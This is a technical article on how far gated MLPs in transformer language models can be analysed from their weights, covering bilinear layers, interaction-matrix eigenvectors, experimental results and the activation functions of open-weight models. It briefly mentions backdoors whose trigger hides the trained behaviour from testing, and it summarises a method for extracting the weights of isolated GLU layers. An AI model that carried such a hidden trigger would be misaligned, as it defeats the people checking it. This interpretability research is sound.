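# How close the MLPs and other components of deployed language models are to forms that can be analysed from their weights

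## Gated MLPs and what it means to read a network from its weights

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Almost every language model in wide use is a transformer, a stack of near-identical blocks that each have two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) then transforms the vector at each position separately. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, so anyone who wants to know what a model computes has to account for them.

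Researchers mostly study MLPs by running the model on text and recording its activations. They can also use algebra to derive what a layer does from its trained weights, without running the model. This works well for one kind of MLP and badly for the kind most models use, even though the two differ by a single scalar function. The questions are how much that function matters and what is lost by removing it. Closed laboratories do not publish their architectures, so any statement about what deployed models contain relies on open-weight models and technical reports.

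### Inside a transformer block

The model first looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix. Each attention or MLP layer then adds its output to the vector at every position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

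Because layers only add to the residual stream, a person can trace the connection between two of them by multiplying the output matrix of the earlier layer and the input matrix of the later one. The product, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, shows how strongly the later layer picks up each thing the earlier layer added, and calculating it requires no text.

Attention can partly be analysed in the same way. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions, then applies softmax (exponentiate every score, divide by the total) to get weights that sum to one, and outputs a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions. One matrix product governs the scores and another governs what the head moves. Each can be inspected on its own, though softmax still comes between them. A normalisation step before each layer also rescales the vector to a standard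 size. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their analysis on the grounds that it can be merged into the neighbouring matrices, up to a scale factor that varies with the input.

The MLP is where they stopped. Their paper concentrates on models with attention only, because they had made much less progress on MLPs.

The activation function φ makes a plain MLP hard to analyse from its weights. The layer computes D φ(Gx), where the matrix G maps the input vector x to a longer hidden vector, φ acts on each hidden entry separately, and D maps the result back. Without φ, the layer would be the single matrix DG. If φ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, the layer becomes D M(x) G x, where M(x) is a diagonal matrix with a one for every hidden entry that is positive at this x and a zero for the others. Each on-off pattern gives a different product matrix,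 and n hidden entries allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Finding out which pattern applies requires computing Gx. Sharkey (2023) points out in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that this is circular. In general, the factor on each hidden entry is φ(z)/z, where z is the entry's value before φ, so calculating the factor already requires the nonlinear result that it should explain.

### The family

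Most current models use a gated MLP, which has two input matrices:

MLP(x) = D(φ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

G is the gate matrix, U the up matrix and D the down matrix; ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. Each hidden entry is φ(z)·u, where z is an entry of Gx and u is the matching entry of Ux. The members of the family differ only in φ. The two ungated layers in the table have no U.

| Layer | Formula | One hidden entry |
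|---|---|---|
| ReLU MLP | D ReLU(Gx) | max(0, z) |
| Squared ReLU | D (ReLU(Gx))² | max(0, z)² |
| GLU | D(sigmoid(Gx) ⊙ Ux) | sigmoid(z)·u |
| ReGLU | D(ReLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux) | max(0, z)·u |
| GeGLU | D(GELU(Gx) ⊙ Ux) | z·Φ(z)·u |
| SwiGLU | D(swish(Gx) ⊙ Ux) | z·sigmoid(z)·u |
| Bilinear | D(Gx ⊙ Ux) | z·u |

Here sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, which has a similar shape. GELU and swish are both smoothed versions of ReLU.

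*Primer* (2021) notes that squared ReLU equals ReGLU when U and G are the same matrix, since max(0, z)·z is max(0, z)². Some models also clip or smoothly limit large values in a gated MLP, which is called a capped gate below.

From ReGLU down, every entry in the last column is the bilinear product zu times a factor between 0 and 1: either 0 or 1 for ReGLU, depending on the sign of z, Φ(z) for GeGLU, sigmoid(z) for SwiGLU, and a constant 1 for the bilinear layer. For example, suppose the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with z = x₁ + x₂ and u = x₁ − x₂. The bilinear entry is then x₁² − x₂². The ReGLU entry is x₁² − x₂² when x₁ + x₂ is positive and zero otherwise. The SwiGLU entry is (x₁² − x₂²)/(1 + e^−(x₁+x₂)), which is not a polynomial.

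A full-size bilinear layer works the same way. If g is a row of G and w the matching row of U, then zu is the sum over all j and k of gⱼwₖxⱼxₖ. The coefficients gⱼwₖ depend only on the weights. Sharkey collects them into a third-order tensor (a table of numbers with three indices, one for the hidden entry and two for the inputs). Features are directions in activation space that seem to stand for particular things. Sharkey shows that when several features are present at once, a bilinear layer's output is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, so each pair can be studied separately and the results added. A ReLU MLP's output can't be split this way, because the effect of one feature depends on all the others together. Bilinear layers are worth using because folding in D and choosing one output direction reduces the tensor to a single interaction matrix.

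### Where the bilinear layer came from

Bilinear layers are usually traced to *Three New Graphical Models for Statistical Language Modelling* (Mnih and Hinton, 2007). Its log-bilinear model predicts a vector for the next word as a linear function of the preceding words' vectors, then scores each candidate by its dot product with the prediction. The model is called "bilinear" because the score is linear in the context and linear in the candidate. The connection to today's layer is a bit loose, because the two factors in the 2007 model come from different words, while both factors in a bilinear MLP are projections of the same x, which makes the output quadratic in x.

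Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) introduced the GLU for convolutional language models in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to keep gradients from shrinking as they passed back through many layers. An earlier gate multiplied a tanh by a sigmoid, and both factors scale the gradient down. The GLU leaves one factor linear, which gives the gradient a clear path. They also brought the bilinear layer into deep language modelling, as a control that removed the remaining sigmoid to measure how much it contributed. They credited the idea for this layer to Mnih and Hinton.

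*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) added the gate to the transformer's MLP, dropped the bias terms and replaced the sigmoid with ReLU, GELU or swish, giving ReGLU, GeGLU and SwiGLU. Shazeer also tested the bilinear version. A gated layer has three matrices where a plain MLP has two, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count and computation equal. Shazeer offers no explanation for why gating helps and attributes it to "divine benevolence".

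Sharkey first proposed the bilinear layer for interpretability in a 2023 note. The note was motivated by superposition, the apparent ability of networks to represent more features than they have neurons. If the number of features is exponentially large, listing them all is hopeless, but a person might still understand the rules by which a layer builds features out of other features. Sharkey also used the layer's tensor form to extend the framework of Elhage and colleagues to a one-layer transformer with an MLP. The expansion contains a term for tokens that reach the MLP directly, terms for tokens that pass through attention on the way to one of the two input matrices, and a term for tokens that pass through attention on the way to both. The formula keeps the attention patterns, including their softmax, so it is not a polynomial in the tokens. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites Sharkey's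 note as its inspiration, and *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), which Sharkey co-authored, turned the proposal into a working method.

### Weights against activations

Most interpretability work studies activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces as it processes text. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a wide network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction means something a person can name. A transcoder is similar but learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so that its sparse units can stand in for the layer.

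Pearce and colleagues object that dictionaries of this kind show which features are present but not how the MLP forms them. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, object that nobody knows how much of what a sparse autoencoder learns reflects the model and how much reflects the data.

A sample of inputs can also miss differences between models. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On ordinary data, where the trigger never appears, the model's outputs can match those of a clean copy even though their weights differ.

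Analysing a network's weights could establish statements that hold for every input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove one for networks made only of polynomial parts. They define a similarity score, calculated from the weights, that equals 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. Testing a finite sample of inputs cannot establish this without further assumptions. Scores below 1 support a weaker claim, because in the version they use, the score measures agreement averaged over Gaussian random inputs, which are distributed differently from text.

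In practice, weight-based analysis often needs some data to choose where to look, even when the formula itself needs none. A layer's weights determine what it would do with any input, but how often a given interaction occurs depends on the data. A comment under Riggs (2026), *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, gives the example of a steering vector added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The weights of a bilinear layer are enough to compute how that vector interacts with itself and with the output directions of earlier layers, but not how it interacts with the token the user is about to type. Sharkey likewise suggests using data to decide which directions in the weights to look at first.

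### Three grades of tractability

People who call a layer "analytically tractable" can mean quite different things, and it helps to keep three grades apart.

A grade-one layer exactly equals a polynomial at every input, and the polynomial's coefficients can be computed from the weights by multiplication and addition. A stack of these layers is also exactly a polynomial, because composing polynomials gives another polynomial. The bilinear layer is the only MLP in the table that qualifies. A tensor transformer applies the same rule to the whole model. Riggs describes it as allowing only polynomial nonlinearities, in attention as well as in the MLP.

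A bilinear network's exact polynomial can still be too large to write out. One bilinear layer has degree 2, two in a row have degree 4, and 32 in a row have degree 2³², more than four billion. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid writing out the polynomial by keeping one modestly sized tensor per layer and working through the layers in order, which is enough to compare two networks. Other questions may have no such shortcut. For instance, splitting a tensor transformer into its separate polynomial terms produces exponentially many of them.

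Layers in grade two are piecewise polynomial. The input space divides into regions, and within each region the layer is exactly a polynomial, which is linear for a ReLU MLP and quadratic for ReGLU and squared ReLU. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) works this out for a single input number, where the regions are intervals. In that case a ReLU MLP is a chain of straight segments and a ReLU-gated one is a chain of parabolic arcs, with another hidden unit's quadratic added to the sum each time the input crosses that unit's threshold. A stack of such layers is also piecewise polynomial, but in practice it has too many regions to analyse easily. ReGLU adds a further difficulty because the gates in a second layer depend on quadratic functions of the original input, which makes the boundaries between regions curve. A claim about one region is exact and covers infinitely many inputs, but a claim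 about all inputs requires checking every region or finding a bound that covers them together.

In grade three, a polynomial can only approximate the function. GLU, GeGLU and SwiGLU belong here because sigmoid, GELU and swish are not polynomials on any interval. For SwiGLU, the hidden entry is close to zu when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and about zu/2 when z is near zero. No polynomial can match both ends, so the error of any polynomial approximation grows without limit in at least one direction. The best polynomial therefore depends on where the values of z tend to fall, so the analysis depends on data as well as the weights.

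Belrose and Rigg minimise the data they need by assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance. They choose the Gaussian because it assumes the least of all distributions with that mean and covariance. It also makes z and u jointly Gaussian. Finding the least-squares polynomial requires averages of φ(z) multiplied by u and by entries of x, and Belrose and Rigg show that each of these reduces to one-dimensional integrals of φ(z) times a power of z. These integrals have closed formulas for ReLU and GELU, and a standard numerical rule computes them to high precision for other functions. The coefficients can therefore be calculated from the weights, the mean and the covariance, without training. The resulting polynomial is the best on average over that Gaussian, but it may be inaccurate on any particular input. The same method works on a ReLU MLP, where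 it can replace the piecewise description with an approximate one if the regions are unmanageable.

Capping the gate can only make a layer harder to analyse from its weights. Hard clipping adds regions of input space, so it drops a bilinear layer from grade one to grade two. A smooth cap such as tanh drops it to grade three.

Tarasov and colleagues give the gated MLP with swish or GELU as the usual form in modern decoder-only models, which generate text left to right. The typical deployed MLP is therefore in grade three, and removing its scalar function φ would put it in grade one. That would make the MLP exact, but the rest of the block would still contain operations that are not polynomials. Softmax needs exponentials and a division, and normalisation divides by the size of the vector.

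## What the weights of a bilinear MLP reveal

A bilinear layer is exactly a quadratic polynomial, but the exact formula may not help a reader understand the layer. The purpose of replacing a SwiGLU layer with a bilinear one is to learn from the weights what the layer responds to, in enough detail to predict how the model behaves. The account must also be short, because several hundred terms per output are hardly easier to use than the original matrices. Experiments on small models show how far layers that were bilinear from the start meet this standard, and there is no reason to expect a converted layer to do better.

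### The interaction matrix

Take one hidden entry, with g the row of G and w the matching row of U. The entry is the product of two dot products, which can be rearranged into a matrix with x on both sides:

zu = (g·x)(w·x) = xᵀ(gwᵀ)x

The matrix gwᵀ is d × d, where d is the number of entries in x, and holds the coefficients gⱼwₖ.

The antisymmetric part of this matrix has no effect. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part, which here are S = ½(gwᵀ + wgᵀ) and A = ½(gwᵀ − wgᵀ). Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx. But Aᵀ = −A, so xᵀAx also equals −xᵀAx and must be zero for every input x. Equivalently, xⱼxₖ and xₖxⱼ are the same product, so only the sum of their two coefficients matters, and in S each coefficient is half that sum.

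The down matrix D then mixes the hidden entries. Choose an output direction r, such as the unembedding vector of a token. Hidden entry i contributes to the output along r with a weight cᵢ, which is the dot product of r with the i-th column of D. The layer's output along r is therefore xᵀQx, where

Q = ½ Σᵢ cᵢ(gᵢwᵢᵀ + wᵢgᵢᵀ)

This is the interaction matrix for r. Belrose and Rigg describe interaction matrices as Hessians, which are matrices of second derivatives (strictly, the Hessian of xᵀQx is 2Q). A bilinear layer has the same second derivatives at every input, but those of a SwiGLU layer change with the input, so no single matrix can describe a SwiGLU layer.

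Because Q is symmetric, it has d real eigenvalues λₖ and d perpendicular eigenvectors vₖ of length 1, and Q = Σₖ λₖvₖvₖᵀ. The output becomes a weighted sum of squares:

xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ(vₖ·x)²

With the cross terms gone, each eigenvector can only raise the output if its eigenvalue is positive and only lower it if its eigenvalue is negative. Keeping the k terms whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the closest rank-k approximation to Q.

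For a small example, let g = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), so that the hidden entry is x₁x₂. The matrix gwᵀ has a single 1 in its upper right corner, and its symmetric part has ½ in both off-diagonal places. The eigenvalues are +½, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −½, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. Written out,

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

| x₁ | x₂ | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
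| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The entry acts as an AND detector. One input alone excites both eigenvectors equally and their terms cancel, while two inputs together excite only the positive one. Neither eigenvector computes AND by itself, and the negative one is closer to XOR (one input or the other, but not both). The AND reading fails for negative inputs because a purely quadratic function gives the same output for x and −x, so (−1, −1) also gives 1.

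Each hidden entry is a product (g·x)(w·x), and the symmetric part of its matrix gwᵀ has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, ½(g·w + |g||w|) and ½(g·w − |g||w|). These have opposite signs unless g and w are parallel. Q adds up thousands of these matrices, so it can have as many as d sizeable eigenvalues. Whether a few dominate depends on training.

Biases fit into the same scheme. If the two projections are Gx + b and Ux + b′, their product expands to

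Gx ⊙ Ux + (b′ ⊙ Gx + b ⊙ Ux) + b ⊙ b′

A bias in a bilinear layer adds linear terms as well as a constant, whereas in an ordinary layer it adds only a constant. Appending a 1 to x and the biases to the matrices as an extra column makes the whole expression purely quadratic again. The last row and column of the enlarged Q then hold the linear terms, and its corner holds the constant. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same appended 1 in stacks of bilinear layers, which could otherwise express only terms of the highest degree. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and saw no harm. They also found that trained models often don't use the extra terms, and rely on some quadratic pattern in the data where a learned constant would do.

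### Three ways into the tensor

Each output coordinate has its own Q, and together the Qs make up the layer's third-order tensor. For a layer the size of those in LLaMA-3-8B, an open-weight model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, Tarasov and colleagues put the tensor at about 69 billion entries. The three weight matrices that generate it have only about 176 million, so writing out the full tensor takes far more space without adding information. Pearce and colleagues offer three ways to reduce the tensor, depending on which features the analyst already has.

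An analyst who has features for both the input and the output can rewrite the tensor in terms of them. For an output direction r, two input features f and f′ interact with strength fᵀQf′. Multiplying this strength by both features' activations gives that ordered pair's contribution to the output along r. When the features come from a sparse autoencoder, only a few are active on any one token, so only a few pairs contribute. The result is as accurate as the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, which is never perfect.

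If only output features are available, the analyst computes Q for each one and then finds the eigenvectors of Q. These give the input directions without a dictionary of input features. The largest object this requires is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 17 million entries. Most of the published results use this method.

An analyst who has no features to start from can use a higher-order singular value decomposition, which Sharkey suggested in 2023. The simplest version flattens the two input indices into one, which turns the tensor into an ordinary matrix with one row per output coordinate, and then applies a standard singular value decomposition. Each resulting term pairs an output direction with an interaction matrix, and its singular value measures its importance. In a classifier of handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that the most important output direction roughly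 separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line (mainly 5). The next direction separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke.

This method doesn't require storing the tensor's 69 billion entries in memory. The inner product of the symmetric matrices of hidden entries i and j is ½[(gᵢ·gⱼ)(wᵢ·wⱼ) + (gᵢ·wⱼ)(wᵢ·gⱼ)]. These values for all pairs of hidden entries, combined with D, are enough to find the output directions and their singular values. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, avoid building a similar object in much the same way.

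A harder problem is that the directions may not mean anything. Tarasov and colleagues point out that decompositions of this family are not unique, because an analyst can mix the directions, compensate elsewhere and recover the same tensor. The higher-order singular value decomposition chooses among the possibilities by requiring perpendicular directions, but this is a mathematical convention and need not match anything the network learned.

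### Image classifiers

The clearest results come from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The 2024 workshop paper *Weight-based Decomposition* and the later paper by Pearce and colleagues both use a model with a linear embedding, a bilinear layer and a linear output layer. The output layer has one vector per digit, so researchers don't have to search for meaningful output directions. The embedding weights map each eigenvector back to pixels, so a researcher can view it as an image.

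Many of the leading eigenvectors look like parts of digits. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive but generally match evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit are large enough to matter. In the workshop paper's model, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, and Pearce and colleagues report a drop of only 0.01% with a handful. The leading eigenvectors were similar across separate training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 (1 means the same direction).

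Dooms and colleagues note that even linear models can solve MNIST, so a short quadratic account is not very surprising. Even on this easy task, looking at one eigenvector alone can be misleading. In the workshop paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image and probably cancels this mistake, as the two terms cancel in the x₁x₂ example.

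Pearce and colleagues also tried a problem with a known answer, an interpretability challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. Researchers had to work out the rule behind a classifier's yes-or-no labels. The rule was to answer yes if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1, or that picture with its greys inverted. Earlier solvers combined several methods and needed the dataset and a hint. When Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task, its interaction matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and the matching eigenvector measured the required similarity. The rule suits a bilinear model unusually well, since squaring the similarity treats a match and an inverted match alike. This was the one task where biases helped a lot, because the model needed a threshold for answering yes. The method can't solve the original challenge, because its network isn't bilinear.

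The strongest evidence that the eigenvectors matter to the model comes from adversarial masks, which are patterns that cause errors when added to an image. Pearce and colleagues built theirs from the weights, without optimising anything or running the model. Eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so adding one to an image would activate others too. To avoid this, they took the ten leading positive eigenvectors and used a pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse) to find a mask whose dot product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy and pushed answers towards 3. The same masks did much less damage when their pixels were randomly shuffled.

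The weights also showed overfitting. Without regularisation, the models put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, which digits rarely reach. Pearce and colleagues could cause misclassification even with a mask confined to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. Adding random noise to the training images removed the edge patterns and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether noise also reduces the number of important eigenvectors, but weight decay, which penalises large weights, clearly does.

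### Language models

Language models are harder to analyse because their inputs are not pictures and most have many layers. *Weight-based Decomposition* starts with a one-layer transformer without normalisation, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In a model this shallow, the tokens themselves can serve as features, so no autoencoder is needed. The embedding gives the input directions, an attention head's matrices show how an earlier token reaches the MLP, and the unembedding gives the output directions. Of the 100 largest interactions for one attention head in predicting a quotation mark, 99 paired a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon.

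The same model's eigenvectors were less tidy. For the output direction, the researchers took the unembedding vector of "swim" and subtracted the average for nine other verbs, to remove features that apply to any verb. One positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as the subject, and one negative eigenvector to water that people don't swim in, such as puddles and baths. The top positive eigenvector responded both to phrases like "love to", which any verb can follow, and to text about putting on clothes, where "swim" begins "swimsuit". The researchers computed the eigenvectors from the weights, but could describe them only by finding the text that activated them most.

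In a deeper model, the unembedding is no longer enough, because later layers also use what an MLP writes to the residual stream. For a six-layer TinyStories model with about 33 million parameters, Pearce and colleagues took their features from sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's inputs and outputs. They describe one circuit in detail and say that they cherry-picked it.

The circuit handles negation. One output feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words like "good" more likely to come next. Its largest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that would otherwise make negative words more likely. Features of the same kind don't interact much with each other, so the output feature depends on both kinds being present. If the context makes "bad" likely, adding "not" switches the prediction to "good".

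This is the x₁x₂ detector at a larger scale. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest, like +½ and −½ in the small example. A sentiment feature alone excites both eigenvectors about equally, so their terms cancel. When a negation feature is also active, the positive eigenvector dominates. The two-term formula has a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. On those inputs, the two squares account for about 58% of the variation in the feature's strength. That is good for two terms out of 512, but it leaves a lot unexplained for a hand-picked case.

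Pearce and colleagues checked whether this was typical by testing many features in the same model and in two larger ones, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text from the FineWeb dataset. About two thirds of the way through each model, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of around 0.65 with a feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features.

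These averages cover only inputs on which the feature is active, so an approximation that wrongly predicts a strong activation when the feature is inactive would score no worse. Pearce and colleagues explain that they left out the inactive cases because noise dominates them and correlations there are generally lower. This is a reasonable way to study what drives a feature, but ruling out unexpected activations requires testing the inactive cases too.

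### How much comes from the weights

The eigenvectors can be computed from the weights once someone has chosen an output direction. In the deeper language models, that direction comes from an autoencoder trained on data. To measure how much this dependence on data matters, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the output of the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before.

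| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation, two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Loss recovered and the reconstruction error barely change, while the mean correlation more than triples, even though the language model's weights are the same throughout. So whether this layer has a simple structure depends on the output directions as well as on the layer itself.

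On a favourable reading of the table, longer training may bring the autoencoder closer to the directions the layer really uses, and the layer looks simple along those directions. The undertrained autoencoders give this some support. Their features fall into two groups, one approximated well and the other badly, and the second group shrinks with training. The correlation was also still rising at the last doubling, so 0.59 may not be the limit. But a researcher who stopped early would not have seen the problem in the usual quality measures, and nobody has shown that the directions converge.

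Even with a good output direction, the eigenvectors may not match the meaningful input directions. Suppose a layer's output along r is (a·x)² + (b·x)², where a and b are two meaningful directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The eigenvectors of Q must be perpendicular, and a and b aren't, so the eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b instead, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The formula is still exact, but someone who names each eigenvector will be describing a mixture of the two features. Superposition makes this likely in language models, because a model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't make all their directions perpendicular.

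Training gives a network little reason to keep features in separate eigenvectors if they rarely occur together. *Weight-based Decomposition* gives the example of digit images that each occupy only one quarter of the frame. A single eigenvector could then contain an unrelated pattern for each quarter, and the patterns would rarely interfere. Features of language also rarely occur together, because most words are absent from any given context. Pearce and colleagues also do not guarantee that an eigenvector has only one meaning, and they expect the problem to be worst where many eigenvalues are large. They suggest replacing the eigenvectors with a sparse dictionary learned from the tensor, whose elements would not have to be perpendicular.

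Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, treat perpendicular components as an advantage because an editor could remove one without disturbing the others. They assume that training minimises the squared distance between Q and a target matrix in infinitely small steps, and that Q already lines up with the target's components. Under these assumptions, each component approaches its target strength independently. In experiments on tasks with a known algebraic structure, such as addition modulo 97, they report removing learned behaviour more selectively than in a ReLU network. A language model trains on next-token prediction and has no target matrix, so the argument doesn't apply to it as it stands.

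Bilinear layers can also be used to study other models. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose features are quadratic forms and applied them to the activations of Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small open-weight model. An ordinary feature picks out a direction, but a quadratic one can pick out a curved shape, such as an ellipsoid. When the researchers forced each feature to combine only a few squares, five dimensions captured most features well. Without that constraint, the features used nearly all the available dimensions. Autoencoders that differed only in how strongly they favoured sparsity shared 15–50% of their individual features, although the overall spaces they covered matched by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. The researchers have not yet tested what happens to the model when they remove a feature. The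 algebra describes the autoencoder exactly, but it does not make Qwen's own MLPs any easier to analyse from their weights.

Pearce and colleagues suggest that the part of Q left out of a circuit could be used to prove a limit on the layer's output. In the simplest version, an analyst keeps the k largest terms, and the error at any input x is then at most |λₖ₊₁| times the squared length of x, where λₖ₊₁ is the largest omitted eigenvalue. This limit is loose. If normalisation gives the entries of x an average square of 1, the squared length is d, so in a model with 512 dimensions the limit is 512|λₖ₊₁|. On an input that points in a random direction, that term contributes only about |λₖ₊₁| on average. To get a tighter limit, the analyst has to specify which inputs can occur, and the weights of this one layer don't contain that information.

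## Measuring how far deployed MLPs are from bilinear ones

The eigenvector results above come from layers that were bilinear from the start of training. Applying them to a deployed model requires knowing which type of MLP the model uses and how much of that MLP's output a bilinear layer with the same weights would reproduce.

### What open-weight models use

| MLP | Open-weight models | Tractability |
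|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 to K2.6, Marin's 535B model, Domyn Edge | Grade three |
| GeGLU | Gemma | Grade three |
| Squared ReLU | Nemotron 3, Amazon Ergo | Grade two |
| Capped gate | gpt-oss, Step 3.5 Flash, Kimi K3 | Grade three |

None of these models uses a bilinear layer. Many are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. For these models, the table describes an individual expert.

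Moonshot AI changed the activation function in its Kimi series between versions. The model card for *Kimi-K2.5* lists SwiGLU, and SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) gives the same function for K2.6. The card for *Kimi K3*, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, lists SiTU-GLU instead. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page expands SiTU as Sigmoid Tanh Unit and quotes two settings for it from the configuration file, 4 and 25. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training and a different kind of attention in 24 layers, so its MLPs presumably still use SiTU-GLU.

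*Step 3.5 Flash* (StepFun Team, 2026) describes SwiGLU experts with activations clipped to keep values from growing without limit during training. Amazon (2026) released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, and Raschka (2026), in *Blog and Notes*, lists squared ReLU experts among the model's features.

Summaries of new models often leave out the activation function φ. Most of the autumn 2026 entries in Raschka's gallery, for example, cover attention and expert routing in detail but don't mention φ. The configuration file that comes with the weights usually specifies it, although a reader may still have to check the model's code to see whether the layer has a gate, biases or a cap.

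Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the architectures of Claude, GPT and Gemini. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma, but these are weak evidence about what the flagship models contain.

### Adding the outputs at x and −x

Swish, GELU and ReLU share a property that makes the comparison with a bilinear layer exact:

φ(z) − φ(−z) = z

For ReLU, one of the two terms is zero and the other gives z. For swish, the left side is z·(sigmoid(z) + sigmoid(−z)), and the two sigmoids sum to 1. GELU works the same way, with Φ in place of the sigmoid. The tanh formula many programs use to approximate GELU also has this property.

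Now take a gated MLP without biases and reverse the sign of its input. Both Gx and Ux change sign, so

MLP(−x) = −D(φ(−Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Adding this to MLP(x) gives

MLP(x) + MLP(−x) = D((φ(Gx) − φ(−Gx)) ⊙ Ux) = D(Gx ⊙ Ux)

The right side is the bilinear layer with the same three matrices. We call it the SwiGLU layer's bilinear counterpart, B(x). In the small example from earlier, z = x₁ + x₂ and u = x₁ − x₂, so the input (2, 1) gives z = 3 and u = 1. The SwiGLU entry is 2.858 at (2, 1) and 0.142 at (−2, −1). These add up to 3, the value of x₁² − x₂² at (2, 1).

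A gated MLP is therefore half its bilinear counterpart plus a remainder:

MLP(x) = ½B(x) + R(x), where R(x) = ½(MLP(x) − MLP(−x))

| Layer | One hidden entry of ½B | One hidden entry of R |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | ½zu | ½z·tanh(z/2)·u |
| GeGLU | ½zu | z·(Φ(z) − ½)·u |
| ReGLU | ½zu | ½\|z\|·u |

The methods for bilinear layers apply to ½B without approximation. An analyst can use the trained G, U and D of a Qwen3 layer to compute the interaction matrix Q for a chosen output direction and find its eigenvectors, but Q contains no information about R.

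B gives the same output for x and −x, while R's output changes sign, so the layer's outputs for x and −x differ only because of R. Swapping G and U also leaves B unchanged, since zu = uz, so only R depends on which matrix is the gate.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) uses this split to recover a layer's weights from its inputs and outputs alone. Shi and Fu first estimate second derivatives, which give candidates for the line each gate row g lies along, but not g's length or sign. They then use R, which is the same for g and −g, to fit g's length together with the matching up row and down column. They get the sign from the hidden entry's share of ½B, which changes sign with g. With high-precision arithmetic, they recovered layers or parts of layers from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with median errors below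 1%. They queried each layer in isolation, and nobody can yet derive a layer's responses to such queries from a complete model's final output.

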